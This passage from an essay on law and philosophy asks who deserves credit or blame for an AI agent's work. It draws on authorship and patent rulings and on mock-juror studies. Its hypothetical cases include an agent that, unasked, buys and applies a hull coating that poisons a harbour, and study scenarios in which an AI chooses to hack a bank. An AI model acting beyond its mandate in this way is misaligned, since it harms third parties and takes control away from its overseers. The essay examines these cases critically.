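Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. They may belong to the user, designers, legislators or others. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws even if its driver has an eccentric view of them. An AI agent can therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the control of the person who gave it the task.

Veluwenkamp found a deeper ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Later writers on meaningful human control had generally assumed that systems should track people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this assumption can't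 be right if the theory rests on Fischer and Ravizza's. Drug addicts act on their motivating reasons, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons they have for stopping.

The choice of which reasons count matters in a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss. A commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, though these are bad. If only normative reasons count, the weapon does not track the relevant reasons.

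However, normative reasons also create a problem. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons, which are to bring about as much happiness as possible. If so, the operator's reasons are no different from the designer's, and we can't determine who is responsible for a system from the fact that it tracks good reasons. Veluwenkamp considers three solutions and prefers to use tracking to judge whether the system behaves as it should, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

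That division makes sense for harms. Everyone had a reason not to poison the harbour, so it would be odd to ask whose reason the agent ignored. The division works less well for credit. If a painter has an AI system make the sky green, there may be no fact that makes green the right colour for everybody, and the painter is connected to the picture by having wanted it that way.

### How much understanding?

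Tracing is also vague about how much a person must know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. They doubt commanders could be relied on to assess all this merely because a procedure required it.

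Someone who is only "in the position to understand" satisfies their definition, though. On a lenient reading D qualifies, because D could have read the requests and knew what the job was. But they also say that tracing should ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. D was not motivated to do anything, so D fails on a stricter reading. The stricter reading is better for deciding whether the agent was under control at the time, because a warning can't prevent a bad outcome if nobody reads it. The lenient reading is closer to the drunk-driver example and better for deciding whether D can plead ignorance afterwards.

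The standard for understanding also can't be too high. It is reasonable to expect a person to know what kinds of things an agent might do. For example, someone who gives an agent a purchasing account should know that it might buy something. But nobody could meet a standard that required predicting each action, because an agent may act differently when given the same request twice.

### Reasons that form along the way

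Tracking seems to assume that people have their reasons before the system starts work. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (September 2026) argues that this is often untrue of creative work. A songwriter might ask an AI system for a cheerful melody, notice an odd, sad phrase in the result, and realise that the song ought to be about grief. If control meant carrying out the original intention, the songwriter would have lost control just as the song became more personal.

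A system can also follow a request exactly while its user controls very little. In Cao's example, a user asks for a picture of a cat in boots and gets one, but the system's default style may have determined everything else in the picture. The user can ask for more versions and pick one, but may still be choosing among possibilities that the system laid out. Personalisation can make this worse, because a system that keeps offering what the user liked before may leave them little room to develop new tastes.

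Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

1. The creator's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to new material and surprises.
2. The creator evaluates these changes and accepts, rejects or rethinks them, instead of passively absorbing the system's preferences.
3. The changes make a real difference to later choices and to the direction of the work.
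4. The creator can reject what the system offers, have that rejection affect what comes next, and start in a direction that the system did not suggest.

In a minimal version of tracing, an identifiable person must understand what the AI did in the work and what the AI's limits are, as far as the task requires, and must be able to answer for the key choices. That person does not need to know how engineers train neural networks.

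Cao's third condition asks whether the work would have developed differently if the person's reasons had been different. This is the most useful condition because it deals with people who make up their reasons afterwards, such as someone who gets a striking picture by luck and then claims to have intended it. Saved drafts and rejected versions could provide evidence, although Cao does not offer a way of measuring this. The creator does not have to be able to put the reason into words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" can be enough if it consistently guides what they reject and revise.

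The fourth condition is more debatable because it depends partly on the tool. The same person with the same taste could meet it with a responsive system and fail it with an unresponsive one. This makes sense for a theory of control, but it also means that failing the test isn't evidence of a lack of talent.

Cao presents these four conditions as necessary for authorship but not sufficient. Meeting them shows that a person's reasons shaped the work, which may be equally true of several people. A film editor could meet all four and still be only one of the film's authors. The account also leaves open whether an AI system could be a co-author and what a particular country's copyright law should be. The second question depends on the law's purposes as well as on who controlled what.

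### Detailed conception and controlled execution

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the words of a novel, but not the idea itself. Ginsburg and Budiardjo reduce US law on authorship to two requirements, "detailed conception" and "controlled execution". Conception means a creative plan that goes beyond a general idea. In their example, Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince orders a pilot to draw him a sheep but has no such plan, so the pilot is the author of the drawing. Execution means giving the plan a concrete form. Authors can leave this to helpers or machines, provided they constrain how the work is done.

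The US Supreme Court applied similar ideas to the camera in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). A company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Court ruled for Sarony, who apparently did not press the shutter himself, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

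The plan can leave much to chance. Abraham Zapruder meant to make a home movie of President Kennedy's motorcade and filmed his assassination. The court that later heard a dispute over the film did not question that Zapruder was its author. Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that a person can conceive a work by planning the process that will produce it, so the photographer who abandons the camera is the author of whatever it records.

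Authors can also adopt accidental results as their own. In a story from Plutarch that an American judge retold in 1951, a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right threw a sponge at the picture in frustration, and the splash looked like foam. But Ginsburg and Budiardjo would allow this only for someone who carried out or directed the work. Otherwise, a police officer who found a good likeness of a suspect in hours of security footage would become the author of that image. By the same reasoning, someone who has an AI system produce a hundred pictures does not become the author of the best one by selecting it.

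The hardest cases are those in which someone makes a detailed plan but leaves its execution to forces that no one fully controls. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeal court refused copyright to an artist who had planted wildflowers in a park to form coloured patterns, because the garden's appearance was mostly due to nature. Critics replied that he had studied seeds, soil and wind to produce those patterns. Both sides accepted that his claim to copyright depended on how much he had controlled.

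In 2019 Ginsburg and Budiardjo saw even the most advanced machines as faithful agents of the people who designed or used them. If neither the designer nor the user had contributed enough, they held, the output had no author. One reason they gave for seeing machines as faithful agents was that a computer could not, at least at the time, go off on a "frolic of its own", a legal phrase for an employee who abandons the job to do something else. An AI agent that books a shipyard without being asked comes fairly close to doing that.

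### What a prompt controls

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies the same kind of test to people who use AI. The Office concluded that authors keep their rights when they use AI as an aid, and that they can also claim their own creative changes to its output or their arrangement of it. It had already registered hundreds of works on this basis. But it found that prompts alone did not give users enough control over the result to count as its authors, at least with the systems generally available in January 2025.

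The U.S. Copyright Office's main reason was that prompts "function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025). The Office accepted that a very detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements the user wants, but said that such a prompt did not yet control how the system used those elements. Chauvet's note for the law firm Finnegan, *U.S. Copyright Office* (2025), reports the Office's view that a prompt may reflect what the user has in mind without controlling how the system expresses it.

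People who had advised the Office disagreed about this. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, thought a person should be the author of an output if their instructions were detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. The Authors Guild replied that the results were too unpredictable to show such control. Others sent examples of the system omitting things the user had asked for and adding things the user had not mentioned.

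Unpredictability is a weaker argument against a user's control than it looks, since Zapruder could not predict what his film would show either. Making a system predictable also doesn't give its user much control. Some image generators let users set a "seed", a number that fixes the random starting point, so that the same prompt produces nearly the same picture again. The user can then repeat the picture but has not chosen anything more about it. The better argument is that a photographer determines how the scene becomes an image by choosing the lens and angle, while a prompter leaves most such decisions to the system. That argument will weaken as systems follow long instructions more faithfully, and the Office said it would monitor whether its conclusions needed to change.

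The courts have not yet had to decide how much human contribution is enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the developer of the AI system DABUS tried to register copyright in a picture that he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". A federal district court ruled against him in 2023 because copyright requires a human author and, by his own account, he had played no part in generating the picture. He lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

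Jason Allen claimed the opposite. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which he filed in Colorado in September 2024, he challenged the Office's refusal to register a picture that he says he developed through hundreds of prompts to the image generator Midjourney. Unlike Thaler's lawsuit, his therefore raised the question of how much control a person can exercise through prompts.

### Where copyright and patent law part

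Patent and copyright lawyers both use the term "conception", but an inventor needs a more complete idea than an author does. The inventor must have every feature of the claim in mind, while an author's idea can be just a plan for a process with unforeseeable results. The author, however, must then carry out the plan or constrain whoever does. An inventor whose idea is complete need not control the remaining work, as the AZT case showed.

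If a novelist plans every event in a plot and has an agent write the sentences, the Copyright Office's view is that the novelist did not author those sentences, but that copyright still protects any of the novelist's own wording that remains in them.

An unexpected result is less of an obstacle to authorship than to inventorship. A photographer who leaves a camera in the jungle still counts as the pictures' author, even if nobody expected them. A chemist who sets a robot to mix substances at random and goes home has not conceived the mixture that turns out to repel barnacles, and so has not invented it.

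The difference follows from what each right protects. A patent covers a solution however people build it, so courts ask who conceived the solution. Copyright covers a particular form of expression, so courts ask who determined that form. This is why the Office could accept that a prompt reflects its author's conception and still refuse copyright protection. Under patent law, the user would succeed if the prompt contained the complete idea.

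Cao's account is closer to copyright in this respect. A creator who keeps changing direction in response to the work exercises the kind of control Cao looks for. But for an inventor, as in the CRISPR dispute, such changes can suggest that the idea was not yet settled.

### Who controlled the coating?

| | Specified the coating? | Steered its development? | Could stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
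| A | No, only its purpose | No | Not merely by having typed the goal |
| B | In part: a repellent bound to silicone | Yes, towards one chemical route | Not merely by having written the prompt |
| C | Yes, for the altered composition | Yes, for that composition | Not merely by testing panels |
| D | No | No | Yes, at every step |
| E | No | No | No |

C has the strongest claim to have controlled the altered coating. If the seawater tests gave C a reason to change the composition, and C assessed that reason and acted on it, C's part meets Cao's four conditions. B's control extended no further than the prompt, and A had hardly any control.

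This chemistry did not give A, B or C control over the order or the shipyard booking, because none of them had specified or steered either one. If A knew that the agent had a purchasing account, A could have been expected to know that the agent might use it. On the lenient reading of tracing, the poisoning leads back to D, who was in a position to understand what the agent was about to do. On the strict reading, it leads to D only if D understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it. Otherwise, it perhaps leads to whoever in the company gave the agent its account. It does not lead to E, because being named on a form did not give E an understanding of the agent or any means of stopping it.

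## Credit and blame for the same contribution

A typed the same sentence in both versions of the hull-coating story. If that contribution was too small to make A the inventor of the coating, A's lawyer could argue that it was also too small to make A responsible for the poisoned harbour. That argument is at least consistent, unlike the position of a company that credits its employee when dealing with the patent office but blames the agent when dealing with the harbour authority.

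### From credit to blame

The argument for applying the inventorship test to harms has four premises:

1. People deserve credit or blame for a result only to the extent that it came from them.
2. The inventorship test measures how much of a result came from a person.
3. Someone who gives an agent only a goal contributes too little to pass that test.
4. That person contributes no more when the agent's work does harm than when it succeeds.

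It follows that someone who gives an agent only a goal does not deserve blame for the harm it does.

The third premise is the rule that conception requires a solution as well as a goal. The fourth is correct about what A typed but leaves out anything A should have done and didn't. The first two seem plausible together only because "came from" is ambiguous.

### Carelessness, omissions and risks

Much of accident law concerns negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when AI systems cause harm, sets out what US courts generally require. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the injury and be closely enough connected to it, and there must be damage. The study gave its jurors three simpler tests based on part of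 this standard, none of which depends on who came up with the idea. The tests are whether a careful person would have acted differently, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

A person can also be negligent by doing nothing. D contributed to the poisoning by leaving two requests unread. Leaving something unread can be enough for blame if reading it was the person's job, but it can't make anyone an inventor, because it puts no idea in anyone's mind. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing false AI-generated information, and Tech Policy Press considers the penalties right because lawyers have a professional duty to check. The lawyers had not made up the information, and they would have deserved little credit if it had been true.

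People can also deserve blame for taking a risk. Someone who gives an agent an open-ended goal and a purchasing account decides to let it buy things without asking, even though they don't choose what it buys. If other people would have to pay for a bad purchase, that decision needs some care.

If the repellent had broken down harmlessly in the water, D would have been just as careless, but there would have been no poisoned harbour to answer for. The philosophers Gunnemyr and Touborg describe a view of Michael Zimmerman's that fits this case. On his view, luck affects what people are blameworthy for, but not how blameworthy they are. They also discuss an approach that goes back to P. F. Strawson, who tied blame to resentment and thought that we resent people for the attitude they show towards others. On that approach, D's indifference to what the agent was doing is a reason for blame, even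 though D didn't want anyone to be hurt.

The argument fails whether "came from" includes inattention or covers only ideas. If it includes inattention, as a defender of the argument could reply, the first premise holds because the harbour was poisoned partly through D's inattention. But the second premise is then false, because inattention plays no part in the inventorship test. If "came from" covers only ideas, the second premise is roughly true but the first is false.

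### Why patent law sets a high bar

Even as a measure of ideas, the inventorship test wasn't designed to find out how much someone contributed. A patent restricts everyone else, so granting one to a person who only wished for the invention would burden the public for little in return. That is a good reason to require a complete idea, but it has no bearing on whether somebody should have kept a toxic substance out of a harbour.

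The test also excludes people who contributed a lot, such as the NIH scientists who tested AZT against HIV. If they had carelessly exposed a colleague to the virus during those tests, they could hardly have defended themselves by saying the drug was someone else's idea.

Blame is also a burden, and people shouldn't have to bear it for trivial or unforeseeable contributions. That is why negligence requires a lack of care and a foreseeable kind of harm. If someone asks an agent for a train timetable and the agent empties a stranger's bank account, that person has a good defence that doesn't depend on patent law.

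### An incentive to be vague

If blame followed the inventorship test, people who specified less would be blamed for less. B, who named a chemical route, would be more exposed to blame than A, who named none. A company could protect its staff by training them to write shorter prompts. The instruction that exposed them to the least blame would be to keep growth off the hulls by any means, even though it gives the agent the most freedom to do something dangerous.

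A company also has some reason not to write a vague prompt, because it would lose its patent. But many tasks produce nothing patentable, and a company worried about a large claim for damages might gladly give up a patent, while the people who use the harbour have no say in that choice.

Even if these objections are right, someone who specifies a harmful method usually deserves more blame than someone who specifies only a harmless goal. It doesn't follow that the second person deserves none.

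### The credit-blame asymmetry

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that credit and blame have different standards. Recklessness or negligence can be enough to deserve blame for unintended harm. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person has to make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something. Someone who carelessly publishes harmful text from a language model may therefore deserve blame, while a student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit even if the paper is excellent.

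They expect this to produce "achievement gaps", in which people who supervise machines doing useful work can't claim the results as their own achievements. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, concludes that the more users rely on such help, the more blame they risk and the less praise they can earn. That may be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the asymmetry is mistaken.

A better objection is that the argument compares credit for making something with blame that is often for failing to prevent something. If D had read the shipyard request, realised that the coating was untested and refused the request, D would have deserved credit for the clean harbour. Credit for preventing harm and blame for failing to prevent it seem to follow much the same standard. The asymmetry appears when we compare D's blame for the harbour with D's credit for the coating, which D did nothing to create.

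Patent law only loosely fits the credit half of the asymmetry between credit and blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that whether people can get intellectual property protection for AI output depends on how much labour or creativity they show. But patent law can reward a lucky guess and give nothing for years of hard work on somebody else's idea. The asymmetry is still a reason not to use the inventorship test for harms, because people can be blamed for carelessness but get no credit for it under either standard.

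Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite the medical journal editors' rule that an author of a scientific paper must be accountable for all aspects of it. Claiming credit for a paper therefore means accepting responsibility for its mistakes, but accepting that responsibility is not enough to make someone an author.

### Robin's blog post

Several of the same researchers later tested whether the public sees such an asymmetry. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had either written the post by hand with information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either useful or full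 of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

When Robin used the standard model instead of writing by hand, participants gave Robin about 25 fewer points of credit in the United States, 19 fewer in the United Kingdom and 12 fewer in China. Blame did not differ significantly in the United States or China, but British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the model. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore.

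Robin got more blame than credit in every condition, including when Robin used no AI. The gap between credit and blame therefore exists without AI, although the standard model widened it in the United States and the United Kingdom. Earp and colleagues warn that comparing the two ratings directly is risky because they used different scales. The evidence for the loss of credit is firmer because it compares ratings on the same scale. But Robin only skims the post in every version, so the experiment shows only how people judge a careless user.

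Using a model trained on Robin's own writing restored most of the lost credit. In the three countries with a handwritten condition, Robin got about as much credit for using this model as for writing by hand. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two studies with 774 British participants, in which training a model on an artist's past work also increased the credit for paintings. If B had trained the agent on B's own laboratory notebooks, the public might well give B more credit for the coating. A patent examiner would still ask whether B had thought of the compound.

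### Henry Brown and the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested nearly the same distinction that patent law draws between a goal and the means of reaching it. They recruited British and American participants online and told them about a user, Henry Brown, and an AI system that stole millions from a bank by hacking accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

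In the first experiment, with 50 people, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the bank. In the second experiment's three versions, Brown told the AI to hack the bank, asked only for money, or said only that he needed funds for a political campaign. In the third version, the AI set its own goal and chose the means. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for the second experiment, but the group sizes they give add up to 162.

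The third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| What happened | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: human asked for money, AI chose hacking | 42 | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| Second: human told AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Second: human asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
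| Second: AI chose both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| Third: AI told human to hack | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Third: AI asked for money, human chose hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

People blamed Brown more than the AI when he set both the goal and the means, but blamed the AI more when it chose the means. They blamed him almost equally for asking for money and for merely mentioning his plans, so stating a goal seems to have added very little blame. This resembles the patent rule that a goal alone does not count as conception of an invention.

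But the comparison is flawed because the story describes Brown as "a malicious user" only in the version where he orders the hack. He also asks for a crime in that version. So the extra 37 points of blame may be a response to his bad intentions and have little to do with how much he specified. A better test would have the user specify a method that looks harmless but isn't, as B may have done.

The resemblance to patent law is also only partial. Someone who supplies only a goal gets no share in a patent, but Brown still got about 50 points of blame for doing that. Even the order to hack the bank was far from a complete plan, since the AI had to find the security flaws, get past the protections and move the money. If that method had been a patentable invention, Brown would not have conceived it. People still gave him 87 points, and they seem right to have held him responsible. Under the argument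 from inventorship, he would have escaped blame by leaving the difficult part to the AI.

Reversing the roles reveals another problem with that argument. Participants gave 87 points of blame to a human who hacked the bank on instructions, but 47 to an AI that did the same. They gave 50 to a human who vaguely asked for money and 26 to an AI that made the same request. If they had judged only what each party contributed, the scores in each pair should have matched. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse or depart from instructions.

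A fourth experiment, also with 160 people, added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both, so they were willing to blame an omission by someone far removed from the crime. With the developer in the story, ratings of the AI barely changed, but ratings of Brown fell, especially when he had asked the agent only for money and left it unsupervised, although one might expect the lack of supervision to count against him.

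### Why public opinion doesn't settle it

Carro and Lagnado say their work describes how people judge, not how they should. In their fifth experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his average blame fell to 28 points, from 50 in the earlier experiment, even though he had done nothing different. If a description of the software can nearly halve his blame, the ratings are a poor guide to what he deserves.

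Some of the AI's 74 points may come from people's general ideas about machines rather than anything in the story. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that people blamed both users and developers heavily for harmful decisions by AI systems. Whether they also blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense.

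Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story close to the harbour case. Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot. People's judgements of how wrong the action was did not differ significantly between the three, but they depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer accept that people can be mistaken in blaming a machine, but argue that blame is a social practice, so a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually gain moral and legal significance. That gives lawmakers a reason to notice the habit, but it doesn't tell us what A deserves.

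Public opinion is still relevant in countries where juries decide who was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors about accidents involving AI, including whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. These two factors come from a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. When jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, the party with more of these factors received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of 381 comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled randomly. Parties for whom jurors gave identical answers often received quite different shares, so the factors are better for ranking parties by fault than for estimating how much fault each receives. But obligation and capacity are much closer to what matters about D than conception is.

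### The nearest human

In many accidents, the person closest to the machine gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

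The study by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Mock jurors were first allowed to assign fault to the AI itself, and 36% did so in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45% but lowered the company's to 30%, even though the AI was the company's own product.

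In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim when they lost the option to blame it. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it would include jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which is how US courts often divide a share that nobody can collect. In 26 of the 95 answers where this comparison was possible, the user or the victim got more than scaling up would give them. No comparison group answered twice while keeping the option to blame the AI, so some jurors may just have changed their minds. The results show blame moving towards people near the machine, but this is only half of what Elish described, because the users in these stories were not necessarily powerless.

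Companies can encourage people to blame users. Tech Policy Press says the short notice under ChatGPT's answers, which tells users to check important information, subtly makes checking their job. The notice is good advice, but a user may be unable to check an answer that only an expert could judge. Blaming that user for every error would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

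### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida is a useful test of Elish's idea because a jury had to divide the fault between the driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

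CBT News reported that Tesla argued McGee alone was at fault. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee two-thirds. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. They added $200 million in punitive damages.

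In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending that summer. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and its allies urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict. They argued that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard, and that the punitive damages were excessive.

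McGee fits part of Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, because he was the nearest human and received two-thirds of the fault. But he had considerable control, since he could have kept his eyes on the road, so his share doesn't seem to include blame that belonged to someone else. It also didn't protect Tesla, which faces a bill of about $243 million. The case would have been closer to a moral crumple zone if the jury had accepted Tesla's argument that the driver was solely to blame.

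But McGee may have had less control than it seems. The jury heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which Tesla said should have been excluded. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, thought the judge was right to reject that objection, because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature for years. A driver who believes the car can drive itself will probably watch the road less. Companies can therefore reduce people's control by what they tell them as well as by how they design the machine, and it would be unfair to ignore this when dividing the blame.

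The verdict shows that jurors can consider more than the nearest human's role when they assign blame, at least when the victims' lawyers give them reasons to, but it doesn't show that they usually do. CBT News called it the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident tied to Autopilot, and cases that settle or never reach a lawyer produce no verdict to study.

D's position is somewhat like McGee's. D had the power to stop the agent and was not using it. But if the company sent D hundreds of requests a day and measured how quickly D cleared them, it had good reason to expect D would stop reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did. The company would then deserve a substantial share of the blame, even if D's click was the last human act before the coating reached the water.

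### Who deserves blame for the harbour?

- A deserves some blame if A knew, or should have known, that the agent could spend money and act outside the company without further instructions. If A reasonably thought it would only recommend a coating, A deserves none.
- B is in the same position as A as far as the order and the shipyard are concerned. B also chose a coating that works by repelling sea life, and deserves further blame if a chemist in B's place would have foreseen the danger to the harbour and warned someone.
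- C deserves no blame merely for testing and improving a coating. That changes if C's alteration carelessly made the repellent seep out, or if the seawater tests gave signs of this and C kept quiet.
- D deserves the most blame of the five. D had the job of checking, the information in the requests and the power to refuse them. The company shares the blame if it made careful checking impractical.
- E deserves none, because E had no part in the work and no means of stopping it. If E had knowingly accepted the job of supervising the agent, doing nothing would have been a serious failure. But the company merely put E's name on a form, and blaming E would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

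## Naming an inventor or author who did not contribute

E did nothing, yet the company put E's name on the patent form. Some patent offices would never check whether E contributed. Under one part of copyright law, a person can even be the author of a work that the law defines as not written by a human.

### Fiction, presumption or assignment

A legal fiction treats something as true for a particular purpose even though everyone may know it is false. The United Kingdom has one for computer-generated works, which its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines as works that a computer generates when there is "no human author". The Act treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create such a work as its author. A rival cannot defeat this rule by proving that the person wrote nothing, because the rule applies only to works that no human wrote.

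US courts presume that a patent names its true inventors. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until somebody disproves it. It saves a lot of pointless investigation, since most patents probably name the right people, but a competitor with clear and convincing evidence can overturn it.

The law can also assign a right to someone without treating them as the one who did the work. Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, an invention that an employee makes while doing research as part of the job generally belongs to the employer. The employee is still the inventor and has a right to be named on the patent.

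Suppose a competitor finds emails proving that E had no part in the coating. The emails would defeat a presumption in E's favour, but they would not affect a legal fiction that did not depend on E's contribution, or a rule that gave the company the rights directly.

### The German DABUS ruling

German judges disagreed about Thaler's applications. In 2021 one panel of the Federal Patent Court told the patent office to accept him as the inventor of the food container, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate it. In 2023 another panel, considering his application for a "neural flame", concluded that the office could not grant a patent on an AI-generated invention unless the applicant falsified the information about the inventor (Sandys, 2023). Thaler's lawyers replied that putting false information in a patent application would set a dangerous precedent.

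In decision X ZB 5/22 of 11 June 2024, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for patent cases, upheld the 2021 ruling. According to the summary that Germany sent to WIPO, only a human being can be named as the inventor, and applicants must name one even if they used AI to find the invention. That person's contribution must have "substantially influenced the overall success", and the designation must be clear and coherent.

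The court considered Thaler's note about prompting DABUS legally irrelevant, so the office could not refuse the application because of it. The note also did not make the designation incoherent. This makes sense if prompting can be a sufficient contribution, because a person can then truthfully say both "I am the inventor" and "I prompted the machine that generated this".

The standard of influencing the overall success comes from German cases about joint inventors, where it excludes people whose help made no real difference. The USPTO similarly borrowed the Pannu factors in 2024 and later dropped that approach, but the German ruling stands.

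Influencing a success is much easier than conceiving an invention, because a person can influence a result by choosing the problem, paying for the computers or telling the agent to work faster, without any idea of the solution. On a generous reading, A passes by typing the goal, because the agent would not have looked for a hull coating otherwise. On a stricter reading, "substantially" excludes a contribution that anybody who wanted a coating could have made.

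### "Any human would do"

The court didn't say which reading is right. Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, argues that the court upheld the requirement of a sufficient contribution in principle but disregarded it in practice. Thaler's note gave the judges an obvious reason to doubt that he was the inventor, but they accepted the note on the form without addressing what it implied about him.

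Kim calls the resulting attitude "any human would do". She warns that it could make naming an inventor a legal fiction and allow trivial involvement to count as inventorship, particularly where nobody is likely to contest the claim.

German law makes a challenge to the named inventor unlikely. The patent office does not check whether the right person is named. Only someone whose invention was taken can attack the patent on that ground, so a competitor who discovers that the named person contributed nothing cannot. If an AI agent found the solution, no human victim exists to complain. Even a demanding standard would therefore have little effect, so part of Kim's criticism concerns the German system and would have applied whatever the judges had written about contributions.

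In the judges' defence, the case was about a form, and a court hearing such a dispute doesn't have to investigate how an invention came about. But that also makes the ruling weak authority for the view that prompting is enough, since nobody tested whether Thaler's prompting had substantially influenced anything.

### The case for the ruling

Malte Köllner, one of Thaler's German patent attorneys, said in an interview with Klos (2024) that a human always significantly influences the generation of an AI-generated invention, and that the kind of influence does not matter and need not be creative. In his view, whoever gives an AI system a suitable problem can therefore be named as the inventor of its solution.

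Köllner is probably right that there is always some human influence. Even when agents work without supervision, somebody built them and somebody chose to run them. But if every AI-generated invention has a qualifying human, the requirement never excludes an invention from protection, which is close to Kim's complaint. It would still exclude particular people, such as E, and the company would have to name someone who qualifies instead.

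The ruling does let applicants tell the truth. Under the 2023 decision, someone with a purely AI-generated invention had to either lie or lose the patent. After the 2024 decision, Thaler could describe what happened and still go ahead with his application. An honest record helps anyone who later wants to know how people and machines divide inventive work. This is a reason to accept the note, but it doesn't show that the prompter is the inventor. A legislature could get equally honest records by adding a box to the form for inventions that no human conceived.

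Köllner also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions follow from Article 7 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under that article, protecting intellectual property should contribute to technological innovation and to social and economic welfare. The article doesn't define an inventor, and someone who thought such patents would burden the public for little benefit could cite it against him. Kim agrees that the ruling may encourage people to use AI on technical problems, but she objects that the court seems to have put that incentive ahead of the idea that inventors earn their title.

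If the aim is to encourage investment, it would be simpler for Parliament to give the patent to the company that ran the agent and leave the inventor's name blank. This would also avoid giving someone like A a scientific reputation for typing a sentence. The German court could not create such a right itself, because the law it had to apply requires the form to name a human inventor.

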